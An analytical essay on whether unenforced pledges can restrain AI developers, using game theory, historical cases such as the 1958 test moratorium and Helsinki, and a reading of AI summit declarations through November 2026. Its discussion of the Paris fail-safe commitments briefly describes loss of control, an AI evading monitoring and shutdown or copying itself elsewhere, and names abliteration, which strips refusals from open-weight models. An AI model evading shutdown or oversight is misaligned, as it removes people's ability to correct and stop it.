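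Downs and colleagues acknowledge some possible exceptions. The treaties that removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe and cut conventional and strategic forces required deep reductions with little enforcement. But the Soviet political system was collapsing, so nobody can say how many weapons Moscow would have kept without the treaties. They also admit that their argument loses its force if prisoner's dilemmas are rarer in international politics than they suppose. In an assurance game, states could keep a demanding agreement without any threat of punishment, provided each was confident enough that the others would keep it too.

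The number of promises an AI company has kept is poor evidence of uptake, because the company would have the same record if its pledges required little change.

### When a catastrophe enforces the agreement

Fear of a common disaster can give people a reason to cooperate even when no one penalizes those who don't. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied this with groups of people who could contribute money to avert a simulated climate catastrophe. When the players knew how much they needed to contribute, cooperation was almost assured, even if they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be. Cooperation collapsed when they were unsure how much was needed.

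Suppose ten countries will each lose 50 unless they contribute 100 between them. If each gives 10, they avoid the loss. A country that withholds its share saves 10 but loses 50, so it has no reason to withhold as long as the others pay. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe." The countries still need to coordinate, because none of them wants to pay alone.

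If the threshold could instead be anywhere between 50 and 150, with every value equally likely, each unit contributed after the total reaches 50 lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That unit costs the contributing country 1 and saves it an expected 0.5, but it saves the ten countries an expected 5 in total. The countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma, where all would be better off if everyone gave more, but each does better by giving less.

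If the range were only 40 wide, a unit would lower the chance by 2.5 points and save its contributor 1.25, which is more than it cost. Cooperation can therefore sustain itself only if uncertainty is below a certain point. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Groups' behaviour changed sharply around the point their theory predicted, from cooperation below it to failure above it.

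Other experiments had broadly similar results. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015) found in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* that every group succeeded when the threshold was known, and that uncertainty generally did harm. In experiments where players made pledges first, contributions followed pledges closely if the threshold was known. When it was uncertain, players pledged less than they had said the group needed, then gave less than they had pledged. Even so, groups facing an uncertain threshold did better than groups with no threshold.

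AI resembles the uncertain case. Researchers do not know at what level of capability, if any, developers would lose control of a system, and some doubt that such a point exists. A company that takes one more step can expect most of the profit, while any added risk falls on everyone. The climate players at least agreed that there was a threshold and how much they would lose by missing it.

Climate risk also depends on everyone's total emissions, whereas a single developer might cause an AI catastrophe. That difference would help if everyone knew the level at which AI becomes dangerous, because a company that crossed it would harm itself too, and few would want to. If they don't know the level, the least cautious company sets the risk for all the others.

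Governments and companies can agree on a limit of their own, such as a cap on computing power or a maximum score on a test of dangerous abilities. Everyone then knows where the limit is, but crossing it does not automatically cause a disaster, so a company that believes the real danger lies further on will be tempted to cross it. Research that narrows the uncertainty about where the danger begins may therefore do more for cooperation than better wording in the agreement.

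### Which game AI developers are playing

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave an early and pessimistic answer in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each chooses how much care to take, and care slows it down. The team with the best combination of skill and speed wins, and the less care it took, the more likely a disaster is. The model also includes enmity, or how much a team would mind a rival's success. A team with no enmity is as happy for a rival to build the AI safely as to build it itself, so it has no reason to take less care.

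In the model, danger can increase with more teams and more enmity, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, it also increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind also knows how much it could gain by being slightly less careful. But the teams have no chance to make promises or build trust, so the model is more useful for understanding the danger of competition than for judging whether a pledge could reduce it.

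Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield were more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They agreed that competition could lead companies to spend too little on safety, but saw this as a collective action problem that companies and governments could make easier. They argued that cooperation becomes more likely when the parties trust one another, share the benefits of cooperating and the harm from failing to, and know that a company that cooperates alone loses little and one that exploits the others gains little.

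In the worked game, trust corresponds to p and the other factors correspond to the four payoffs. Raising the value of mutual restraint from 4 to 5 in the first version lowers the confidence a company needs from two-thirds to one half. It falls by the same amount if holding back alone is worth 1 instead of 0, if racing alone is worth 2 instead of 3, or if mutual racing is worth 1 instead of 2. A government could make such changes by rewarding careful companies when it buys AI systems, or by making developers liable for harm. A company might then act on a declaration it would otherwise have ignored.

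In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman apply the argument to states. They examine the case for an American race to superintelligence, which rests on the assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that on those assumptions a race would invite a great-power war, and could also end in loss of control over the AI or in damage to liberal democracy. They conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game.

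In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage a rival's attempt at dominance, for example through cyberattacks on its AI projects, and argue that this threat can deter the attempt. In the worked game, sabotage lowers the payoff from racing alone, which could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. This works only if rivals notice the attempt in time and attacking does not start the war they are trying to avoid.

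Much of the disagreement depends on how likely a company or state thinks racing alone is to end in catastrophe. Suppose racing alone is worth 0 if it ends in catastrophe and 6 otherwise, and leave the other payoffs as they were. A company that puts the risk at one in two expects 3 from racing alone, so it is in the assurance game, while one that puts the risk at one in six expects 5 and is in the prisoner's dilemma. The second company will race whatever it hears. The first would like to hold back, but if it knows what its rival believes, it will race too, because it gets 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone.

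So AI developers may not all be playing the same game. A declaration could reassure companies that already fear the same outcome, but it would not persuade a company that thinks the danger is small, though evidence about the danger might. Companies' public statements are a poor guide to which kind they are. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for industry coordination in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). A company in an assurance game would do that, but by Aumann's argument a company that planned to race would also want its rivals to slow down.

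### Pledges that wait for others

A company that promises to hold back no matter what its rivals do risks ending up with nothing, and it may later withdraw the promise, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor. It could instead promise to hold back only once enough others have made the same promise, so that everyone carries on as before until then.

In the worked game, suppose both companies are racing, each can sign such a pledge, and signatories keep their word. If only one signs, nothing changes and both get 2. If both sign, the pledge takes effect and both get 4. A company therefore loses nothing by signing, whatever it believes about its rival. This holds even if racing alone is worth 5, because the rival of a company that refuses to sign will keep racing too.

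Once the pledge takes effect, the two games differ again. If racing alone is worth 3, each company prefers to keep its promise as long as it is confident the other will. If racing alone is worth 5, each would rather cheat. A conditional pledge removes the danger of signing alone, but not the temptation to cheat later.

International agreements often start this way. The Paris Agreement on climate change took effect only after at least 55 parties that accounted for at least 55 percent of global emissions had joined. The threshold matters. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 requires ratification by all 44 states on a list, so any of them can block it, and it has never come into force. A pledge by AI companies might need to include every developer near the frontier, but not every small company that uses AI.

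Checking whether signatories keep their promises is harder than checking whether enough states have joined a treaty, because states deposit formal documents when they join. The Washington Naval Treaty limited warships in the 1920s. Downs and colleagues recount that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, and that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. American officials knew about or suspected some violations, but domestic politics prevented an effective response. If governments had trouble measuring warships, they will probably find it harder to find out what a company is training in its own data centres.

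Speed of detection matters as much as certainty. Take the version in which racing alone pays 5, and suppose the companies receive their payoffs every month and look twelve months ahead. A company that cheats from the start gains an extra 1 each month until its rival finds out. The rival then starts racing too, and the cheat gets 2 less each month than it would have under the pledge. Cheating is worthwhile if it stays hidden for more than eight months. A company that waits until the last few months to cheat has less to lose if it is discovered, so a pledge is safer without a fixed end date. If the race could produce a decisive winner within those eight months, retaliation would come too late.

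A workable pledge would have to name the act it forbids, the companies that must sign before it takes effect, and the evidence that would release everyone from it. "We will slow down if others do" leaves each company to decide whether the others have slowed down enough. A promise not to start a training run above a certain size is easier to check, if inspectors have the access they need and report quickly to people who can act on their findings.

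Inspection carries a risk if Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman are right that knowing a rival's capabilities makes a race more dangerous. To limit that risk, inspectors could confirm that a company had stayed within the limit without telling its competitors how good its latest model was. A mediator that all the companies trusted could also help them sign. Farrell and Rabin note that people often withhold information they would gladly share if they knew what the other side was thinking. Companies could give the mediator their conditional pledges in confidence, and it would publish them only once enough had arrived. A company could then sign without revealing to its investors and rivals that it wanted to slow down, unless enough others had signed too.

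## How earlier unenforced declarations and pledges fared: nuclear weapons, human rights and genetic engineering

The United States and the Soviet Union made a conditional pledge in 1958, when each stopped testing nuclear weapons on the understanding that the other would too. It lasted almost three years. Three later texts also carried no penalty for anyone who ignored them: a letter from biologists in 1974, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, and a sentence about nuclear war that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on in 1985. Historians know a fair amount about what the people involved wanted beforehand, which makes it easier to judge whether the words made a difference.

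### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

No single document set out the nuclear test moratorium. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States agreed in August 1958, after their leaders had exchanged letters, to negotiate a suspension of tests, and that talks opened in Geneva that October. Each side indicated that it would not test as long as the other did not. The pause lasted from November 1958 to September 1961, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

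A promise of "no tests" was clear, and the largest explosions were easy to detect from abroad. But instruments could not reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake, and the negotiators never solved that problem. The Soviet Union had accepted on-site inspections in principle in 1957 without saying how many it would allow. The JFK Library suggests this was because the Soviet government had vastly exaggerated the number of nuclear weapons it could deliver, and inspectors might have found out. In February 1960 the Americans proposed starting with a ban on tests in the atmosphere, and the Soviets refused. A month later the Soviets proposed a voluntary halt to all major tests, which the West refused to accept without better means of detection.

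On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began an extensive series of nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had vowed for months not to be the first to resume testing, as Time's *Nikita Khrushchev* (1961) pointed out that week. He said the Western powers had forced him to resume by threatening war over his plans for a German peace treaty, according to *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests* on Realtime1960s, a website that retells the decade's news day by day. President Kennedy appealed to him to stop, without success, and ordered American tests to resume.

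The promise not to test probably did hold both superpowers back for some of the time. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes pressure for testing on both sides, including from Americans who wanted to try out small battlefield weapons, but neither superpower gave in to it in 1959 or 1960. A sceptic could say that the moratorium lasted only as long as it was easy to keep. Both superpowers had hurried through many tests in the autumn of 1958 and had plenty of results to study, though this explains the first year of the moratorium better than the third.

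A large series of nuclear tests takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists were almost certainly getting ready while their government was still promising not to test, and no inspectors were there to notice. The treaty that followed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which the two sides had never agreed how to check.

### The pause on recombinant DNA, 1974–1975

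By 1973 biologists could cut and join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy the result, which they called recombinant DNA. The bacterium they generally used, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. Scientists at a conference that year asked the U.S. National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. At the academy's request, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, chaired a committee to do so.

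Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment until researchers had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They asked only that researchers think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria. They admitted that the risks were potential rather than demonstrated, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. They also called for an international meeting early in 1975.

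Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". This is hard to prove because nobody was inspecting laboratories, but it is plausible. Academic biologists work to publish, so anyone who broke the pause would have had to hide the results or admit breaking it. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a model without disclosing how it made it.

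The letter's signatories were also unusually credible. They included Herbert Boyer, Stanley Cohen, Ronald Davis and David Hogness, whose recent experiments it cited. They were asking their rivals to give up work that they were giving up themselves, though they were among the people best placed to get ahead by continuing. Only a few laboratories planned such work, and the wait would be short. The letter appeared in July 1974, in both Science and Nature according to Time's *Doomsday*, and the meeting took place the following February. A biologist who made a dangerous bacterium would also have been one of the first people exposed to it.

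That meeting, at the Asilomar conference centre in California, brought together about 150 scientists from several countries, along with lawyers and journalists. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes it as contentious and grueling. The participants replaced the pause with guidelines that let most research proceed with precautions matched to its likely danger.

The funder's leverage explains the lasting system better than it explains the pause. Berg and colleagues had asked the director of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee and consider guidelines. The institutes issued those guidelines only in June 1976, when they made them a condition of their grants. Until then, no such rule threatened the funding of an American scientist who broke the pause, though researchers could see from the letter that rules were on the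 way and may have behaved accordingly. Some scientists may also have complied because they preferred their own rules to any that Congress might write.

### The Helsinki Final Act, 1975

On 1 August 1975, thirty-five states signed the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Helsinki Final Act*, including the United States, the Soviet Union and almost every country in Europe. The Soviet Union had wanted the conference mainly to get other states to accept the borders left by the Second World War. In return it accepted passages on human rights. Preston argues in *Heresy from Lesser Voices* that Soviet leaders signed these because they thought nobody could enforce them. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, doubted that even ten people would understand the document half an hour after the signing.

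The Final Act sets out ten principles. Under the seventh, states agreed to respect human rights, including freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and confirmed that individuals have a right to know and act on their rights. Under the sixth, they agreed to stay out of one another's internal affairs, so a Soviet official could answer a human rights complaint by citing that principle. The signatories said only that each principle should be interpreted in light of the others, and they set up no court to interpret them. They also noted that the document could not be registered at the United Nations as a treaty.

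The states that signed the Helsinki Final Act promised to publish it at home and make it known as widely as possible, so the Soviet government had to show its own citizens what it had promised on human rights. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a few other activists met in the flat of Andrei Sakharov, another dissident physicist, and founded a group to monitor whether the government kept that promise (National Security Archive, *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary*, 2016).

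The best description of the group's method comes from the KGB, the Soviet security police, which was trying to shut it down. According to *About the Hostile Actions of the So-called Group for Assistance of Implementation* (1976), a KGB memorandum to the Communist Party leadership, members collected reports of violations and passed them to governments that had signed the Final Act. Orlov pressed an American diplomat to have the material used at the follow-up meeting in Belgrade, and the KGB noted that he was not seeking support among the Soviet people. The KGB had reasons to exaggerate the threat, but no reason to invent the group's dependence on the Final Act.

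Soviet dissent predated the Final Act, as the same memorandum lists similar groups from 1969, 1970 and 1973. The Act gave dissidents a promise their own government had signed, and 34 other governments to complain to. Activists abroad also took up the cause, including Helsinki Watch, an American organization founded in 1978 that later became part of Human Rights Watch. Snyder, in *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*, credits this network with making human rights a central subject of diplomacy between East and West.

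For years none of this protected the people who used the text. In December 1975 the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, told the Soviet leadership that the country held 860 political prisoners and that the authorities would have to go on jailing dissidents whatever foreigners said. In 1978 a Moscow court sentenced Orlov to seven years in labour camps and five in exile. By 1985 the CIA considered open human-rights activity in the Soviet Union "effectively repressed".

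Scholars disagree about the effects of the Helsinki Final Act. In *The Helsinki Effect*, Thomas (2001) argues that its norms contributed directly to the fall of communism by giving opposition groups a common platform. Preston, following the historian Michael Cotey Morgan, largely agrees. He argues that the Soviet Union did not send its army into Poland to crush the Solidarity movement in 1980 and 1981 because doing so would have wrecked the Helsinki system, and that this restrained Moscow as firmly as a legal duty could have. The example is weaker than it looks, because Morgan himself says that Moscow feared economic as well as political costs, and the Polish government made Soviet intervention unnecessary by imposing martial law in December 1981.

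Edward Lucas replies in a 2025 article for CEPA, a think tank on European security, that almost every notable dissident was in prison or exile by 1984. He thinks communism fell because of its own economic, political and moral failures, and that pressure from Reagan and Margaret Thatcher helped. A reviewer for the Kirk Center, in *The Final Act*, similarly accuses Morgan of believing that ideas matter more than geopolitics.

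Vladislav Zubok makes a subtler objection in a set of reviews that a blog reposted as *Acordo de Helsinque e o fim da Guerra Fria* (2020). He regards Gorbachev's rise as an accident and blames his badly managed reforms for the collapse. He also notes that China's leaders rejected these norms and stayed in power. China never signed the Final Act, so its case fits Thomas's argument too. But Zubok usefully explains the contrast by arguing that Soviet leaders thought of themselves as Europeans and wanted Europe to accept them. A government that doesn't care what the other signatories think will have less reason to mind when they remind it of its promises.

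Gorbachev used the Helsinki principles to defend his reforms against conservative colleagues. He may have believed in them, or just found them a convenient argument for what he already meant to do. In 1990 the Russian republic's supreme court annulled Orlov's conviction, partly because he had been criticizing officials for failing to keep international agreements on human rights. The Helsinki text had changed what dissidents did within a year, but it took more than a decade and a new leader before it had much visible effect on how Moscow treated them.

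### "A nuclear war cannot be won", 1985 and 2022

At their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in a joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and that neither side would seek military superiority. The leaders themselves were meant to act on this, and the people who carried it forward were mostly their own negotiators. Two years later, the two leaders signed a treaty that abolished their countries' land-based intermediate-range missiles.

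The sentence may have helped, because it gave both governments a premise that neither could easily disown. But Reagan had already said the same thing to Congress in 1984, and Gorbachev had strong economic reasons to spend less on weapons. The more demanding promise not to seek military superiority made less difference. Reagan kept his missile defence programme, which Moscow saw as an attempt to gain superiority.

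On 3 January 2022 the leaders of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States repeated the sentence in the White House's *Joint Statement by the United Nations Security Council Permanent Members* (2022). Bugos and Masterson (2022), in *NPT Nuclear-Weapon States Reject Nuclear War*, call such a joint statement rare. In *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement* (2022), Moniz, a former American energy secretary, and Nunn, a former senator, noted that all five had never affirmed the principle together before, and urged the leaders to follow the statement with instructions to their governments.

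Less than eight weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Vladimir Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a higher state of alert. This did not plainly contradict the statement, because the five governments had also said that nuclear weapons should "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war", and a leader who threatens to use them nearly always claims deterrence as the purpose. The statement had no procedure for checking such a claim.

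Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, but the statement deserves little credit for that. No state had used one in war since 1945, and this restraint had already lasted four decades when Reagan and Gorbachev met. Fear of retaliation and the long habit of non-use explain Russia's restraint at least as well. The statement makes it a little more awkward for a signatory to talk as though it could win a nuclear war, and other governments can quote it when one does.

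### What the more effective texts had in common

| | Test moratorium | Recombinant DNA pause | Helsinki human-rights clauses | Nuclear-war sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Clear | Clear and narrow | Broad | Slight, since it allows deterrence |
| Common knowledge | Strong | Strong among biologists | Strong, since every state had to publish the text | Strong |
| Confidence | Weak for underground tests | Apparently enough for a short wait | Low, but hardly needed | Low by 2022 |
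| Uptake | Both superpowers stopped for almost three years | Researchers put off experiments | Quick among dissidents, slow in Moscow | No clear sign |
| Interpretation | Talks failed to settle inspection | A conference, then a funder's guidelines | Follow-up meetings, but no court | None |

The test moratorium collapsed, yet it did more to stop testing than the sentence on nuclear war has done to prevent nuclear war. Nobody has renounced that sentence, but a text can last for decades because it requires very little.

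A small number of actors helped the biologists, who mostly knew one another and could meet in one room. But only three governments negotiated over the nuclear moratorium and they still could not keep it going, while the Final Act had 35 signatories and eventually had some effect. The more important factor was whether somebody with their own reasons kept bringing the text up. Soviet dissidents did this and suffered greatly for it. The American health institutes had more power and ran less risk, because they could write the biologists' rules into their grants. Nobody at home could hold Khrushchev to his vow.

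The biologists and the Helsinki signatories also set a time to meet again. Berg and colleagues asked for a conference to be held in early 1975, so researchers knew roughly how long they had to wait. The Final Act provided for a meeting in 1977, which gave Orlov's group a time and place to present its reports. The 2022 statement by the five leaders set no such time. The test-ban negotiators met often, but each delay gave both militaries more time to argue for testing.

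The Helsinki Accords are a poor model for restraint among competitors. A government that stops jailing dissidents does not fall behind if its neighbour continues, so the human rights clauses could work without much confidence in the other signatories. A pause in testing bombs or training AI models depends on that confidence. The recombinant DNA pause did face competition, but it involved a few academic laboratories and lasted seven months. It would have been a harder test if the biologists had run companies with billions of dollars at stake and no agreed date for starting again.

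### The declarations that nobody studies

These four cases are a biased sample. Historians write books about the Final Act because communism collapsed afterwards, and about the moratorium because a treaty followed. Governments have signed many other declarations that had no visible effect, and few people have studied them closely enough to say why. The cases therefore show some ways a text can matter, but not how often that happens. To find out, somebody would have to list declarations when they are signed, before the outcomes are known, and follow them all.

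The Final Act allows a rough version of that test, because its other promises had the same date, signatories and publicity as the one on human rights. The signatories promised to take effective steps towards general and complete disarmament, a pledge few people now remember. Turkey and Cyprus both signed the promise not to occupy one another's territory, but Turkish troops have stayed in northern Cyprus ever since. The signatories also promised to refrain from using force in their international relations generally, but the Soviet Union, which was one of them, invaded Afghanistan in 1979.

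## What the AI summit declarations ask of their signatories

Governments have issued five main texts through the AI summits since November 2023, none of them binding. Researchers can follow these texts before anyone knows how they turn out. The first four came from summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The fifth came from a smaller meeting, held partly by video, that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026. France calls it the Paris Call, and the Dutch government calls it the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security.

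| | Stated purpose | Addressed to | Strongest verb attached to a specific measure | Signatories | Notable absentees | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Understand and manage the risks of frontier AI together | Governments, with encouragement for developers | "resolve" | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Russia | Further summits |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safe, innovative and inclusive AI | Governments | "support" | Ten countries and the EU | China | Cooperation among safety institutes, and a summit in France |
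| Paris, February 2025 | AI in the public interest, and narrower digital divides | Governments, international bodies and civil society | "launched" | 58 states and various organizations, including China | US, UK | A summit in India |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Spread the benefits of AI widely | Governments and international bodies | "take note" | About 90 countries and organizations, including the US and China | No leading AI state | A summit in Geneva |
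| Paris, November 2026 | Common ways to evaluate frontier models and manage their risks | Governments, developers and researchers | "commit" | Six states and ten companies, though the published lists differ | US, China, Japan, Google, Meta | No date or body |

Diplomats choose the verbs in these declarations carefully. A government that "commits" to a step promises to take it. One that "recognizes" the need for a step agrees that it would be a good idea, and one that "takes note" of a proposal does little more than acknowledge it.

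### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The Bletchley Declaration has the starkest language of the first four texts. Its signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They said developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. They also resolved to identify risks together and to support an international research network. Pouget (2024) writes in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that the Bletchley summit, with strong American support, helped set the tone of the global conversation.

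The Bletchley Declaration does not prohibit anything. Countries could still write their own policies, and developers were expected to be only as open as suited the context. A company could have trained and released any model it had planned without contradicting the text.

The Seoul Declaration lists safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. In it, leaders also supported one another's efforts to create institutes that study and test advanced AI. The declaration doesn't prohibit anything a company might do, but a government that abolished its own institute would have been at odds with it. Companies made more specific promises in a separate document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

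Bletchley's main diplomatic achievement was getting the United States and China to accept the same wording about AI's dangers, but that agreement did not carry over to the next summit, in Seoul. China did not join the leaders who issued the Seoul Declaration. It took part in a ministers' meeting the next day but was not among the 27 countries that, with the EU, endorsed the ministers' statement.

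The ministers' statement came closer to giving direction than the leaders' declaration did. The ministers wanted to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation. They had in mind models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight. An agreed threshold might have meant that no model beyond it could be released without safeguards. The governments meant to develop proposals before the next summit, in Paris.

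The Paris statement of February 2025 contains no thresholds. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the opening presents the summit's work as advancing the public interest and narrowing digital divides. In the French copy on the website of the Gendarmerie nationale, a French police force, safety is now one of seven qualities that AI should have, along with being open to all, inclusive, transparent, ethical, secure and trustworthy. A footnote confines the statement to civil uses of AI, as at the earlier summits, so a government could sign without accepting any limit on what its armed forces do with AI.

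The statement's closest thing to a prohibition is its call to avoid market concentration, which eTrade for all, a trade and development platform, describes as explicit and strong. But the statement sets no limit on mergers or market share, so the call gives no more direction than the safety language does.

Even so, the United States and Britain refused to sign. JD Vance, the American vice president, objected to excessive regulation and would not pledge to foster inclusive AI. *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* (Jackson, 2025) links this to the Trump administration's campaign against diversity programmes, and adds that the United States was reluctant to cooperate with China, which had signed. Britain cited national security and global governance. According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, the British government found the text on governance too unclear in practice.

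Jackson counts 61 countries that signed, while The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* counts 58. The host's declaration, Élysée's *AI Action Summit Declaration*, lists 58 states, followed by bodies such as UNESCO and the European Commission, so the higher figure probably includes a few of those bodies.

The two refusals suggest that governments think these texts matter at least somewhat. Vance could have signed out of politeness if he had thought that nobody would ever quote the statement. Whether he feared that others would use it to argue for regulation or wanted voters at home to see him refuse, he expected people to notice who had signed.

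At New Delhi a year later, the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration. Its main theme is that everybody should share in AI's benefits. The signatories take note of several voluntary schemes, including a charter on spreading access to the computing power and data AI requires. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration because it rules out nothing that an American company or agency might want to do.

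### Who signed in November 2026

The November 2026 text is new in that governments and several leading developers signed one document, with separate duties for each group. France presented it as the first to bring together commitments by AI companies to a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). However, companies had already made commitments in Seoul, in their own document, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models that others can download, was on the list for the Paris statement of 2025.

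It is hard to establish who signed the Paris declaration because two government lists differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese company.

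Japan says it did not sign. ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) quotes the government's spokesman, Minoru Kihara, as saying that Japan was still considering its response and should not yet commit itself to one approach. The nine states on the Dutch list are exactly France and the eight countries whose leaders ABC Color names as participants, so whoever compiled the list may have mistaken participants for signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, also counts six states and ten companies. Those figures are probably right for the first days, though the text remains open to other signatories.

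The published copies also differ in wording. In the Dutch copy and in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories call for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian copy leaves out verification, which would let one company check that another was keeping its word, though the omission may just be left over from an earlier draft. Macron wrote that evening that he had obtained commitments from everyone. Common knowledge of a text is weaker when the signatories publish different versions of it and the host overstates who has agreed.

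Preparation may have been rushed. Kihara said France had sent Tokyo the schedule only in the second half of the previous week, according to UA.News' *Japan's Takaichi calls for international AI cooperation*.

The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign, and neither did the governments of the United States and China, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Some other signatories make specialized products. Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and Synthesia makes video production software. The declaration places its duties on "developers of frontier models" without defining the term, so either company could reasonably say that most of the duties do not apply to it.

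### What the developers promised

The firmest commitment in the declaration is the developers' promise of "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", which they make without the qualifier "where appropriate". The promise also covers models that are still in training or used only by the company's own staff. This matters because a company may use its most capable systems for its own research for months before the public sees them.

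This summit text does rule out running a frontier model, even inside the company, with no means of stopping it. That excludes little, because no company has said it wants to do this, and any company can cut the power to its own servers. A company would have to change its plans only if it had been letting AI agents work across so many machines that it could no longer stop them all quickly.

The words "within their control" also leave out the most worrying case, loss of control. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, spoke about it at the meeting, and ASCII.jp explains it as an AI that evades human monitoring and shutdown mechanisms and keeps running. A developer no longer controls a model that has copied itself to a stranger's computer, or one that people have downloaded and run themselves.

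The developers agreed to have a fail-safe, which could be a shutdown, a pause or a restriction, but they did not agree on any test result or incident that would require a shutdown. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies committed to shutting down their systems when things go awry, which would be a much stronger promise than the one they made. If many people believe the report, they may later hold a company to that promise, but the company could correctly reply that it had only agreed to put a fail-safe in place.

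On evaluation, developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. The declaration doesn't specify how much detail they must give, or when. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish such disclosures with each major model, so they could comply without changing anything.

They also promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The first phrase is reasonable in that a minor update doesn't need testing by a team of weapons experts, but the declaration does not specify who decides what is appropriate, so in practice the company decides. The second phrase goes further, because a company can keep the promise by continuing what it already does. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, had agreed in 2024 to let American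 government testers examine new models, and either could comply fully by continuing that arrangement unchanged.

A more demanding sentence commits all the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognized, under the authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. What this requires in practice depends on the country. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and to report serious incidents without undue delay, so in the EU the sentence largely repeats the law. Where an authority has set no standard, signatories have nothing to comply with. The American and Chinese governments, which oversee most of the leading developers, have not joined the declaration, so they have not committed to setting any standards under it.

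The promise to publish results could do more in practice. The signatories agree to release the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. At present, two companies may test for the same dangerous ability in different ways, so outsiders cannot tell which model is riskier. A company that withheld non-sensitive results would break its promise. But it would also decide which results are sensitive, and the declaration puts nobody in charge of the repository.

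The weakest language concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. One alteration, which engineers call abliteration, removes a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The developers "acknowledge" this risk and the importance of addressing it without losing the benefits of openness. Mistral and Hugging Face can both sign that without changing anything they release. The developers also recognize that companies should monitor emerging abilities and protect staff who report problems, but they commit only to "working on" a clear governance structure.

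### Reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers

On information sharing, the signatories say they are committed to reporting and early warning systems, but the details are much less firm. They "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements so that companies and governments classify incidents the same way and share timely information about serious ones. They also recognize the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

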